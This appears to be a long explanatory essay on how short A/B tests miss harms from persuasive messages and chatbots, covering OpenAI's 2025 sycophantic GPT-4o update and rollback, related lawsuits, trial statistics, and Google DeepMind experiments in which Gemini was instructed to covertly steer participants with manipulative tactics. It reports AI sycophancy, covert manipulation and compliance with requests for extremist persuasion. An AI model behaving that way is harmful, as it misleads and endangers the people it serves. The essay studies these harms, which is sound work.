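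They also warned against applying the result to other countries and platforms. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, and an algorithm that promoted other content might move different people in a different direction. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, attributed the shift to the algorithm amplifying engaging posts, which in this case were more conservative, and not to direct ideological persuasion. On his account, an algorithm can change people's opinions without anyone intending it, and a company that monitored only engagement would have no reason to reverse the change.

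### What Meta's experiments tested

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues report that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Related studies of reshared posts and like-minded sources on Facebook also found no effect on attitudes.

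As Díaz Catalán pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain, the research on Meta's platforms tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no detectable effect either. If people keep following the accounts that an algorithm led them to, switching it off could have little effect even though switching it on had mattered. Quattrociocchi also thought that the two sets of findings complement each other, but he saw the platforms' dynamics and business models as the key difference.

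Meta's results would also look the same if its algorithms had never influenced political attitudes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, as the team did on X.

Experiments in which people leave a platform give some support to the idea that surroundings matter. People who deactivate their Facebook accounts stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, which a change of feed doesn't achieve. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivation reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it reduced self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation also frees up time and cuts people off from friends' posts, so these experiments can't isolate the influence of the accounts people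 had followed.

Changing an algorithmic feed can still affect how its long-term users feel. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility towards the other party, or anti-democratic attitudes, up or down in people's algorithmic feeds. This changed how people felt about the two parties. Moving the specific posts that provoke these feelings may therefore affect them more than replacing the whole algorithm with a chronological feed.

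## Which harms can a short trial miss?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in A/B tests. OpenAI released it to everyone and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

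Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test that gave the update to a small number of users. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. The evaluations and the test both looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

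The update started reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), four employees said that people in the A/B test had preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, but according to OpenAI's account, its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the favourable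 numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

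Users caught HH quickly because its flattery was absurd. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. GG's flattery was evidently easier to overlook, and the rollback made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people. A rollback restores any faults in the earlier version, and an A/B test against that version can't detect faults that both versions share.

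Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases come from a much longer period than the few days HH was available, so they are not evidence of what that update did. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, had started talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH came out. Neither OpenAI nor the Times estimated how much harm HH caused.

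### Users who wanted the old model back

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days Altman promised to keep the old model for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some begged Altman to keep it, and others tried to build copies on their own computers. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a few might grieve as they would for a friend.

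Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. People described what they valued about GPT-4o after using it for a long time, and questioned whether its replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI's decision to replace it was reasonable. In a smaller study of the August protests, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and objected to losing it without warning. People who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users, so these figures don't show how common attachment was among all users.

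*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The protests of August 2025 delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months. An A/B test would probably have counted this attachment as a success, since attached users come back every day.

### What the lawsuits allege

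Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had harmful conversations with their son for months and kept him from reaching out to family and friends (Arshad, 2025, in *Fortune*). OpenAI replied in court documents that his misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, "OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide").

A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs accuse the company of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" would affect people's mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Some courts have dismissed product-liability claims against social media companies on that ground, while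 others have let them proceed.

There were about two dozen suits by July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these states present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

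If the allegations are true, they describe serious harms that OpenAI's tests did not prevent. But lawsuits can't show how often such harms occur, or how many of them would have occurred without ChatGPT. Answering those questions requires a comparison group, and even a randomized comparison can be misleading for several reasons.

### Scores that rise when advice gets worse

A large, well-run trial can still rank the worse version higher if it measures the wrong thing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. After eight exchanges, participants rated the model and their own part in the conflict,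 mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Agreeing model compared with disagreeing model |
| --- | --- |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher |
| Trust in its competence | 8% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher (1.04 points) |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict | 10% lower (0.49 points) |

A company that recorded only the first three measures would release the agreeing model. It also could not rely on participants to object, because they described both models as objective about equally often.

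The comparison model told people they were in the wrong, so some of the difference may come from its disapproval, and the study doesn't show that flattery does worse than neutral advice. The researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault in each conflict, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. And stated willingness to apologize is an imperfect guide to whether someone will, just as people's attitudes to a petition are a poor guide to whether they sign it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the research in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all, and again found that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to repair a conflict.

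Usage can mislead in the same way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but in either case a team that scores a chatbot by return visits will count these users as successes.

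### Harm that takes months to appear

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. The harm from such a schedule could come well after the conversation and any rating she gave the reply.

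Suppose that half of the people an update will eventually harm come to harm within 91 days, and that the risk for the rest stays constant from day to day. The share of the harm that appears within t days is then

1 − 0.5^(t/91)

A seven-day test would detect about 5% of the harm and a thirty-day test about 20%. Real harms may take even longer to start, because some depend on accumulated conversation history. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Few people would reach that stage in a week's trial, and a test that simulates short conversations would never reach it.

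Distress at losing a model is an extreme case of a harm that a short trial can miss, because it appears only when the company takes the model away. If Kirk and colleagues had stopped their four-week experiment a week early, without telling people that their access was ending, they would have missed the jump in sadness in the last week.

### Small changes across large audiences

Even if a team measures the right outcome at the right time, it may have too few people to distinguish a real change from chance. For an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

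n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people with the outcome under the old version and p₂ is the share under the new one. The figure 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions don't differ (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size in the formula (the power).

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
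| --- | --- |
| From 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| From 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 |
| From 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 people | 235,000 |
| From 70 to 77 cases per 100,000 people | 2.4 million |

The campaign group showed each of its emails to 20,000 people. If email B had raised dislike of the rival from 50% to 51%, and the group had surveyed every reader, it would have missed the change about half the time. Yet across four million subscribers, that change would mean 40,000 more people disliked the rival. If one subscriber in twenty replies to a survey, the group would have to write to about 780,000 people per email to get enough replies, which is about 39,000.

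Halving the size of a change quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a series of small steps is very hard to catch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each of five updates raised the share of users dependent on a chatbot by 0.4 percentage points, starting from around 50%, the total rise would be two percentage points. A test with 5,000 people in each group would flag any one of these updates about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a harmless one. Comparing the latest version with the one from a year earlier would make the total rise easier to detect, but product tests usually check whether the new version beats the current one.

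### One case in ten thousand

Suppose an update causes a severe crisis in one of every 10,000 people who use it. In a trial that gives it to 5,000 people, the chance of seeing no crisis at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

So the trial would most likely look clean. Among 100 million users, the same update would cause about 10,000 crises.

A trial in which no one is harmed only loosely limits how high the risk could be. With n participants, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For 5,000 people, that is 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 people out of 100 million. If 1 in 10,000 people had a crisis, a trial of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

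A crisis during the trial wouldn't show that the new version caused it, because some people have crises anyway. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people would have one during the trial with the old version, and 20 with the new version. The trial would need about 235,000 people per group to detect the doubling reliably, with about 24 expected cases in the old-version group and 47 in the other. A list of cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. At a background rate of 10 in 100,000, 10,000 of 100 million users would have a crisis even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would be using it at the time.

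After it released GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. At that rate, a trial of 5,000 people would include three or four of them. But OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse. If an update increased the number of users with these signs by a tenth, 56,000 more people would have them, but a trial would need about 2.4 million users per group to detect the increase.

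Even a trial of ten million people would miss a harm that nobody was looking for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress when the disturbing conversations began. Its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

Automated searches also make mistakes, which matter more when the problem is rare. If one person in 10,000 is in crisis, and software finds every crisis but also flags one in 1,000 people who are fine, about ten of every eleven flags will be wrong. Someone then has to read many private conversations to find the real cases.

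### Vulnerable people inside a good average

An update can help most people and badly hurt a few. If it raises well-being by 1 point on a 100-point scale for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.45 points. The update would look like an improvement in a test that measures only the average.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are among those most vulnerable to constant validation. A team could examine them separately, but a trial with 5,000 people per group might include only 250 of them in each, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about 12 points from 50%.

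The team would also have to identify these people, which means asking about their mental health or inferring it from their conversations. If the team doesn't know which traits matter, it may check many groups and find differences that aren't real. With twenty independent groups and the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but also makes real harms harder to detect.

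Researchers often keep vulnerable people away from risk. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts partly to avoid distressing participants. They found no trait, including age or attitude to AI, that significantly changed the effect of flattery, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. This is good evidence that flattery can influence people who aren't fragile, but much weaker evidence about delusions or self-harm, which the study wasn't designed to provoke. Paid survey panels may also leave out children, whom the state lawsuits emphasize most.

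### People who leave before the end

Dropout can distort a product test just as it distorts a follow-up survey. Suppose 10,000 people use the old version of a chatbot, all of them stay, and 7,000 are satisfied. Another 10,000 get the new version. It upsets 500 so much that they leave, and 6,900 of the remaining 9,500 are satisfied. Satisfaction among current users is higher for the new version, at 72.6% compared with 70%, although it has 100 fewer satisfied users.

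The usual remedy is to count everyone assigned to each version, including those who left, but here the team doesn't know how the 500 who left feel now. True satisfaction could be anywhere from 69%, if none of them are satisfied, to 74%, if all of them are, perhaps because they left after getting what they needed. The new version may therefore have lowered satisfaction by as much as 1 point or raised it by as much as 4. Adding more users won't narrow that range. The team would have to find out what happened to the people who left.

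For severe harms, the users who stop using the product may matter most. Someone in hospital is not going to submit a negative rating, and in the usage records her account may look the same as that of someone who got bored or switched to a competitor.

### People who were never in the trial

A comparison group is useful only if the new version doesn't affect it. But people who saw the new version may talk to people who didn't, a problem called spillover. The subscriber who read email B told her brother about the hospitals. If the campaign group had put him in its comparison group, his opinion might have moved too, and the measured difference between the groups would have shrunk.

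A simple equation shows the size of the error:

shift in a person's views = d × (own exposure) + s × (share of acquaintances exposed)

Own exposure is 1 for people who got the message and 0 for those who didn't. Suppose the message shifts people who get it by 3 points directly (d), and shifts anyone by 2 points through their acquaintances if all of those acquaintances got it (s). If the group sends email B to a random half of its list, and subscribers mostly know other subscribers, both halves shift by about 1 point through their acquaintances. The exposed half then shifts by about 4 points in total and the other half by about 1, so the trial measures a difference of 3 points. If the group then sends the email to everyone, the full shift is 5 points.

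A smaller trial has the same problem. If only one subscriber in a hundred gets the email, almost nobody hears about it from acquaintances, and the measured effect is again 3 points. Either way, the measured effect is 40% smaller than the effect of a full release would be. A trial can also overestimate the effect, for example if people warn their friends that a claim is false.

The team could instead randomize whole towns or groups of friends, so that most acquaintances get the same version. But people in the same town resemble each other, which means that each extra person adds less information. The number of people needed grows by a factor of

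1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting the one-point change would then take some 430,000 people per group instead of 39,000.

A trial can also miss harm to people who are in neither of its groups. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself. An A/B test of her son's satisfaction would not have recorded what happened to her. Cheng and colleagues' study also left out the people its participants had quarrelled with, who might have been waiting for an apology.

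Courts may also treat these harms differently. In April 2026, a federal judge declined to pause a related wrongful-death suit while the state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on which specific risks a company knew about, and that those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

### What better trials would cost

A defender of A/B testing can fairly reply that these are faults of short, small and badly measured trials. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Longer trials, larger samples and better outcome measures would all help, but each has drawbacks.

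Measuring better outcomes can reveal more and reduce the number of participants a trial needs. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a team needs about 9,800 people per group to detect a one-point shift. If it also asks the same question before exposure, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 3,500 per group. But surveys interrupt people, and asking about an issue beforehand may change how they respond to the message. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Counting clicks doesn't require that decision, but measuring unhealthy dependence requires judgments on which users, psychologists and the company may disagree.

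To measure long-run harms, a company needs a holdout group of people it deliberately keeps unexposed for comparison. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and its maker keeps one million of them on the old version for a year. If 10 in every 100,000 users would have had a crisis that year anyway, the comparison could reliably detect a rise to about 13 in every 100,000. By then, an increase of that size would have caused roughly 2,800 extra crises among the other 99 million users. The company could avoid most of these by testing for a year before a wide release, but everyone else would then wait a year for the update's benefits.

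People in a holdout miss real improvements, including safety improvements, and if the old version is the harmful one, the company prolongs their exposure to it. The company also has to keep the old version running. Since OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every two or three months, a year-long holdout would have measured the combined effect of four or five updates, without showing which one caused a difference.

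Larger samples expose more people to a version that may be harmful. In the trial that detects a rise from 10 to 20 crises per 100,000, about 235,000 people use the new version, and about 24 of them have a crisis they would otherwise have avoided. Releasing the same update to 100 million people without a trial would cause about 10,000 such crises, so running the trial is far safer than skipping it. Starting small and checking for harm along the way can make the trial safer still, although repeated checks need stricter thresholds to limit false alarms. But most people in a product test don't know they are in one, and restoring the old version afterwards would not undo those 24 crises.

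## What can protect an audience when a message cannot be recalled?

A team that can't undo a harm has to prevent it, which may mean delaying a release until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when such a delay is worthwhile, considering choices such as whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. If people might learn more about the land's value by waiting, a planner should be more cautious than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

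The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting brings new information. Firms face a similar choice before they buy equipment that has only one use, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the two problems.

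### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose a company has a persuasive message with a 10% chance of being harmful. If the message is harmless, it brings a gain of 1 unit in its first month. If it is harmful, it costs 5 units for each month that the harm lasts. The company can launch now, discover any harm after a month and roll the message back. Or it can spend that month on checks that reveal whether the message is harmful without exposing the audience. From the second month on, it does the same thing under either plan, so only the first month's exposure matters:

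value of launching now instead of waiting = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 × d

Here d is how long the harm lasts, expressed as the equivalent number of months at full strength. If the harm stops at rollback, d is 1 and launching now is worth 0.4 units more than waiting. If d is 10, launching now is worth 4.1 units less than waiting. The two options are equal when d is 1.8.

If harm is proportional to how much people's views shift, the values of d from follow-up studies of AI persuasion fall both above and below that point.

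| How the harm fades | d (months at full strength) | Value of launching now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at rollback | 1 | 0.4 |
| 40% remains from each month to the next | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Most fades quickly but 14% stays, counted over ten months | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Lasts the equivalent of ten months | 10 | −4.1 |

About 40% of the harm remains after one month in both the second and third rows, but they lead to opposite decisions because of the small part that stays. For a vote or a serious injury, d could be much larger than in either row.

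The answer also depends on how likely harm is. At a 1% chance of harm, the break-even point rises to almost 20 months, so a company with good reason to think a message is safe has little to gain from waiting.

Real checks miss some harmful messages. If a check catches a share q of them and never blocks a harmless one, the last term becomes 0.1 × 5 × d × q. With ten months of harm, the delay is worthwhile if the check catches more than 18% of harmful messages. If harm stops at rollback, even a perfect check doesn't justify a month's delay.

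### Checking facts before release

Most checks take much less than a month. The campaign group could have spent half a day reading the rival's bill and calling a hospital before it sent email B to anyone. In the example, a half-day delay loses about 0.015 units. Even if all harm stopped at rollback, the check would make up for that loss by catching 3% of harmful messages.

The best evidence for such checks comes from the conspiracy experiments. When GPT-4o was told to argue truthfully, it lost most of its power to promote false theories but little of its power to refute them. However, this tested an instruction to the model rather than a separate check of its output. In the British experiments, a language model with web search rated claims much as professional fact-checkers did, so software could probably screen two hundred AI-written emails before a person reviewed the doubtful ones. A chatbot's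 operator would need to screen each reply before sending it, because replies are written during the conversation and can't be reviewed in advance.

Fact-checking would still miss most flattery and any misleading selection of true facts.

### Testing on people who agreed to take part

A team can also test a message on a paid panel whose members know they are in a study. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

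Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

The researchers invented the funds, supplements and charities, and no participant's money went into a real investment. Afterwards, everyone watched a video explaining the study and had to take a quiz on it. This is far more protection than people get in an ordinary A/B test, but participants agreed to take part without knowing the study's real purpose. Some thought they were testing a new investment platform.

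The researchers measured beliefs and choices right after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. A later survey would conflict with the debriefing. If researchers debrief people at once, the survey measures the combined effect of the message and the debriefing, but if they wait, people spend weeks with a belief that the researchers know to be unfounded. Waiting is easier to justify with invented products, because someone who still prefers a non-existent supplement a month later has lost very little. A team testing a claim about a real politician can't rely on that justification.

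Panels also share the weakness of other small trials, which is that they rarely detect rare harms.

### What the manipulation tests found

Akbulut and colleagues compared both versions of the AI with the cards. They counted a belief as strengthened if it moved further in the direction the person already leaned, and as reversed if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the AI's side.

| Subject | Beliefs | Actions |
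| --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did | More people were willing to sign a petition, but there was no detectable difference in donations |
| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more, and the one told to manipulate strengthened them most | More people staked bonus money, but there was no detectable difference in requests for an adviser |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences, while the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No detectable difference |

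The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows the AI's effect beyond that of a biased leaflet. Where there was no difference, the AI may still have influenced people about as much as the cards did. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the AI's weak results on health.

Results also differed by country, and India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less. A company that tested a model only on British opinions about policy would therefore have little basis for predicting how it would affect Indian investors.

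Manipulative tactics were a poor predictor of persuasion. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight such tactics when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't, yet the two versions had similar effects on people's policy views. Screening out replies with these tactics would remove some objectionable behaviour but might hardly reduce the persuasive effect.

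In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion by asking them to argue for things like joining extremist groups. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. In the team's earlier tests, from August 2025, all four models the team lists, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, attempted persuasion on nearly all controversial and conspiratorial topics.

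An AI model that refuses to write a message protects the audience completely, because there is no message to recall. But refusal suits only clearly harmful requests. Asking for an email opposing hospital legislation is ordinary politics, and the model may have no way to detect that the email's central claim is false.

### Warning people about manipulation techniques

People can also learn about manipulation before they encounter it, which psychologists call prebunking or inoculation. Warning people about a technique doesn't require predicting the specific claims they will see, which is useful when an AI system gives each person a different argument.

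The most encouraging evidence comes from Orchinik and Rand, who tested a short notice about AI persuasion that cut the change in political attitudes by nearly half. But people read the notice just before the conversation. A school lesson or public campaign would have to work weeks or years later, and people forget corrections within months.

A warning should also cover techniques that work. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, but people who encountered them were less likely to move towards the AI's position. Attacks on an out-group, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, were associated with more movement towards it. These correlations may be misleading, because the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of tests they ran, and the model may have used fear or guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.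 But if the pattern is real, a warning about scare tactics would teach people to resist something that already tends to fail.

A list of tactics also wouldn't help much against a chatbot that persuades by producing dozens of checkable claims. People would need to know that a fluent series of claims can be incomplete or wrong, but knowing this might make them distrust accurate answers too. General reminders about deepfakes may have caused this kind of distrust. To test whether a warning helps people tell honest messages from misleading ones, researchers would have to show them both and check that the warning reduces the effect of the honest ones less.

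### Limiting and recording exposure

Fact-checks, panels and warnings work only against problems that somebody has anticipated, while a limit on audience size also protects people from unexpected ones. If the campaign group had sent email B only to its test readers for the first week, it could have spared the rest of its list any problem found in that time. The limit helps only if problems can be found before the audience grows, so the group lost most of the protection by sending the email to everyone that evening.

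Limiting repeated contact reduces how far effects can build up. In the example where weekly 5-point messages eventually move an audience by 25 points, sending one every four weeks would move it by only about 8.5, measured just after each message. This assumes that effects simply add up, which nobody has shown for political conversations with AI. The illusory truth effect suggests that a loose limit would achieve little, because the second encounter with a claim adds more to how true it seems than any later one.

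A holdout group is useful mainly for the next decision, because the other subscribers will already have received the emails by the time the results are in. If the campaign group never sent persuasive emails to a random 1% of its list, it would spare 40,000 people and could compare them with everyone else after a year of emails. If one in twenty of those 40,000 answered a survey, that would give 2,000 replies, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in dislike of the rival, but not a smaller one.

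An exposure log records who received which message. It doesn't protect anyone by itself, but without one a team can only guess whom to correct, as Facebook and Twitter found when they tried to notify people about Russian accounts. For email B, the log would need only an address, a version number and a date. The group could delete it after a fixed period, perhaps a few months after the election. A chatbot's transcripts would be much more sensitive.

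### What the law prohibits

In the worked example, the audience bears the harm, so a company that counts only its own gains would launch every time, however long the harm lasts. This is one reason for governments to set rules.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator therefore doesn't have to wait until people have been harmed. Still, the threshold may exclude messages that do a little damage to each of many people. For example, a reader of email B loses $20 and ends up with less accurate beliefs, which may not count as significant harm.

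Akbulut and colleagues prefer a broader standard for tests. They argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even when it fails or does no further damage, and that small harms to individuals can add up to large ones across a society. Developers can also observe manipulative behaviour before release, while many of its consequences appear only later.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also covers harmful manipulation and, like the Act, defines it mainly by its outcomes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the safety part of the code, and also serves as the company's framework under a California law on the most advanced models.

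OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sets tiers of model capability for these risks. It has set no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It believes monitoring after release may deal with the risks of manipulation better than testing models beforehand.

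That view is reasonable for some influence operations. A propagandist can ask for a hundred harmless-looking posts, and the harm may become visible only when someone notices fifty accounts publishing them together. But monitoring after release finds a problem after people have seen the content, so it has the same limits as rollback. It works best if OpenAI can stop an operation while its audience is still small.

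### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

OpenAI stopped testing persuasion as a separate danger in April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for severe risks, now tracks three other areas. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

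The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk qualifies under OpenAI's revised plan only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The evidence on how persuasion fades matters for the last criterion, because a gradual shift in opinion that disappears within months would be neither immediate nor irreversible, but a changed election result could be both.

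Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had removed persuasion even from the list of risks it was still researching, and that comparable frameworks at other companies had never included it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the plan again, but the changes it described concerned monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion.

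Google has moved in the other direction. By November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. The current version of the company's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory danger level for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the same effort.

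Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If the model reaches the danger level, staff must write a safety case (a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which a governance body must approve. Google treats small, private releases as less risky than large public ones. It also considers what rival models can already do, so a persuasive model may seem less risky if competitors offer similar ones with weaker safeguards.

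Later versions of a model get a full reassessment only if they have gained significant capabilities or performance and that gain could undermine the earlier safety judgment. This rule could miss an update like the one that made GPT-4o more flattering rather than more capable. The danger level is also meant for severe harm, not for a small increase in dependence among millions of users.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has sections on a manipulation assessment and independent external testing. Outside checks matter because Google decides for itself which risks are acceptable. A commentary on the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest changes but criticized its reliance on internal judgment.

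### The case against strict limits

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a health agency spends a month checking a message about an outbreak, some people may catch the disease before they see it, and sending it later can't undo that. Suppose the message has the same 10% chance of being harmful, but would prevent enough illness to gain 6 units in the first month instead of 1. Sending it now is then worth 0.4 units more than waiting, even if any harm lasts the equivalent of ten months.

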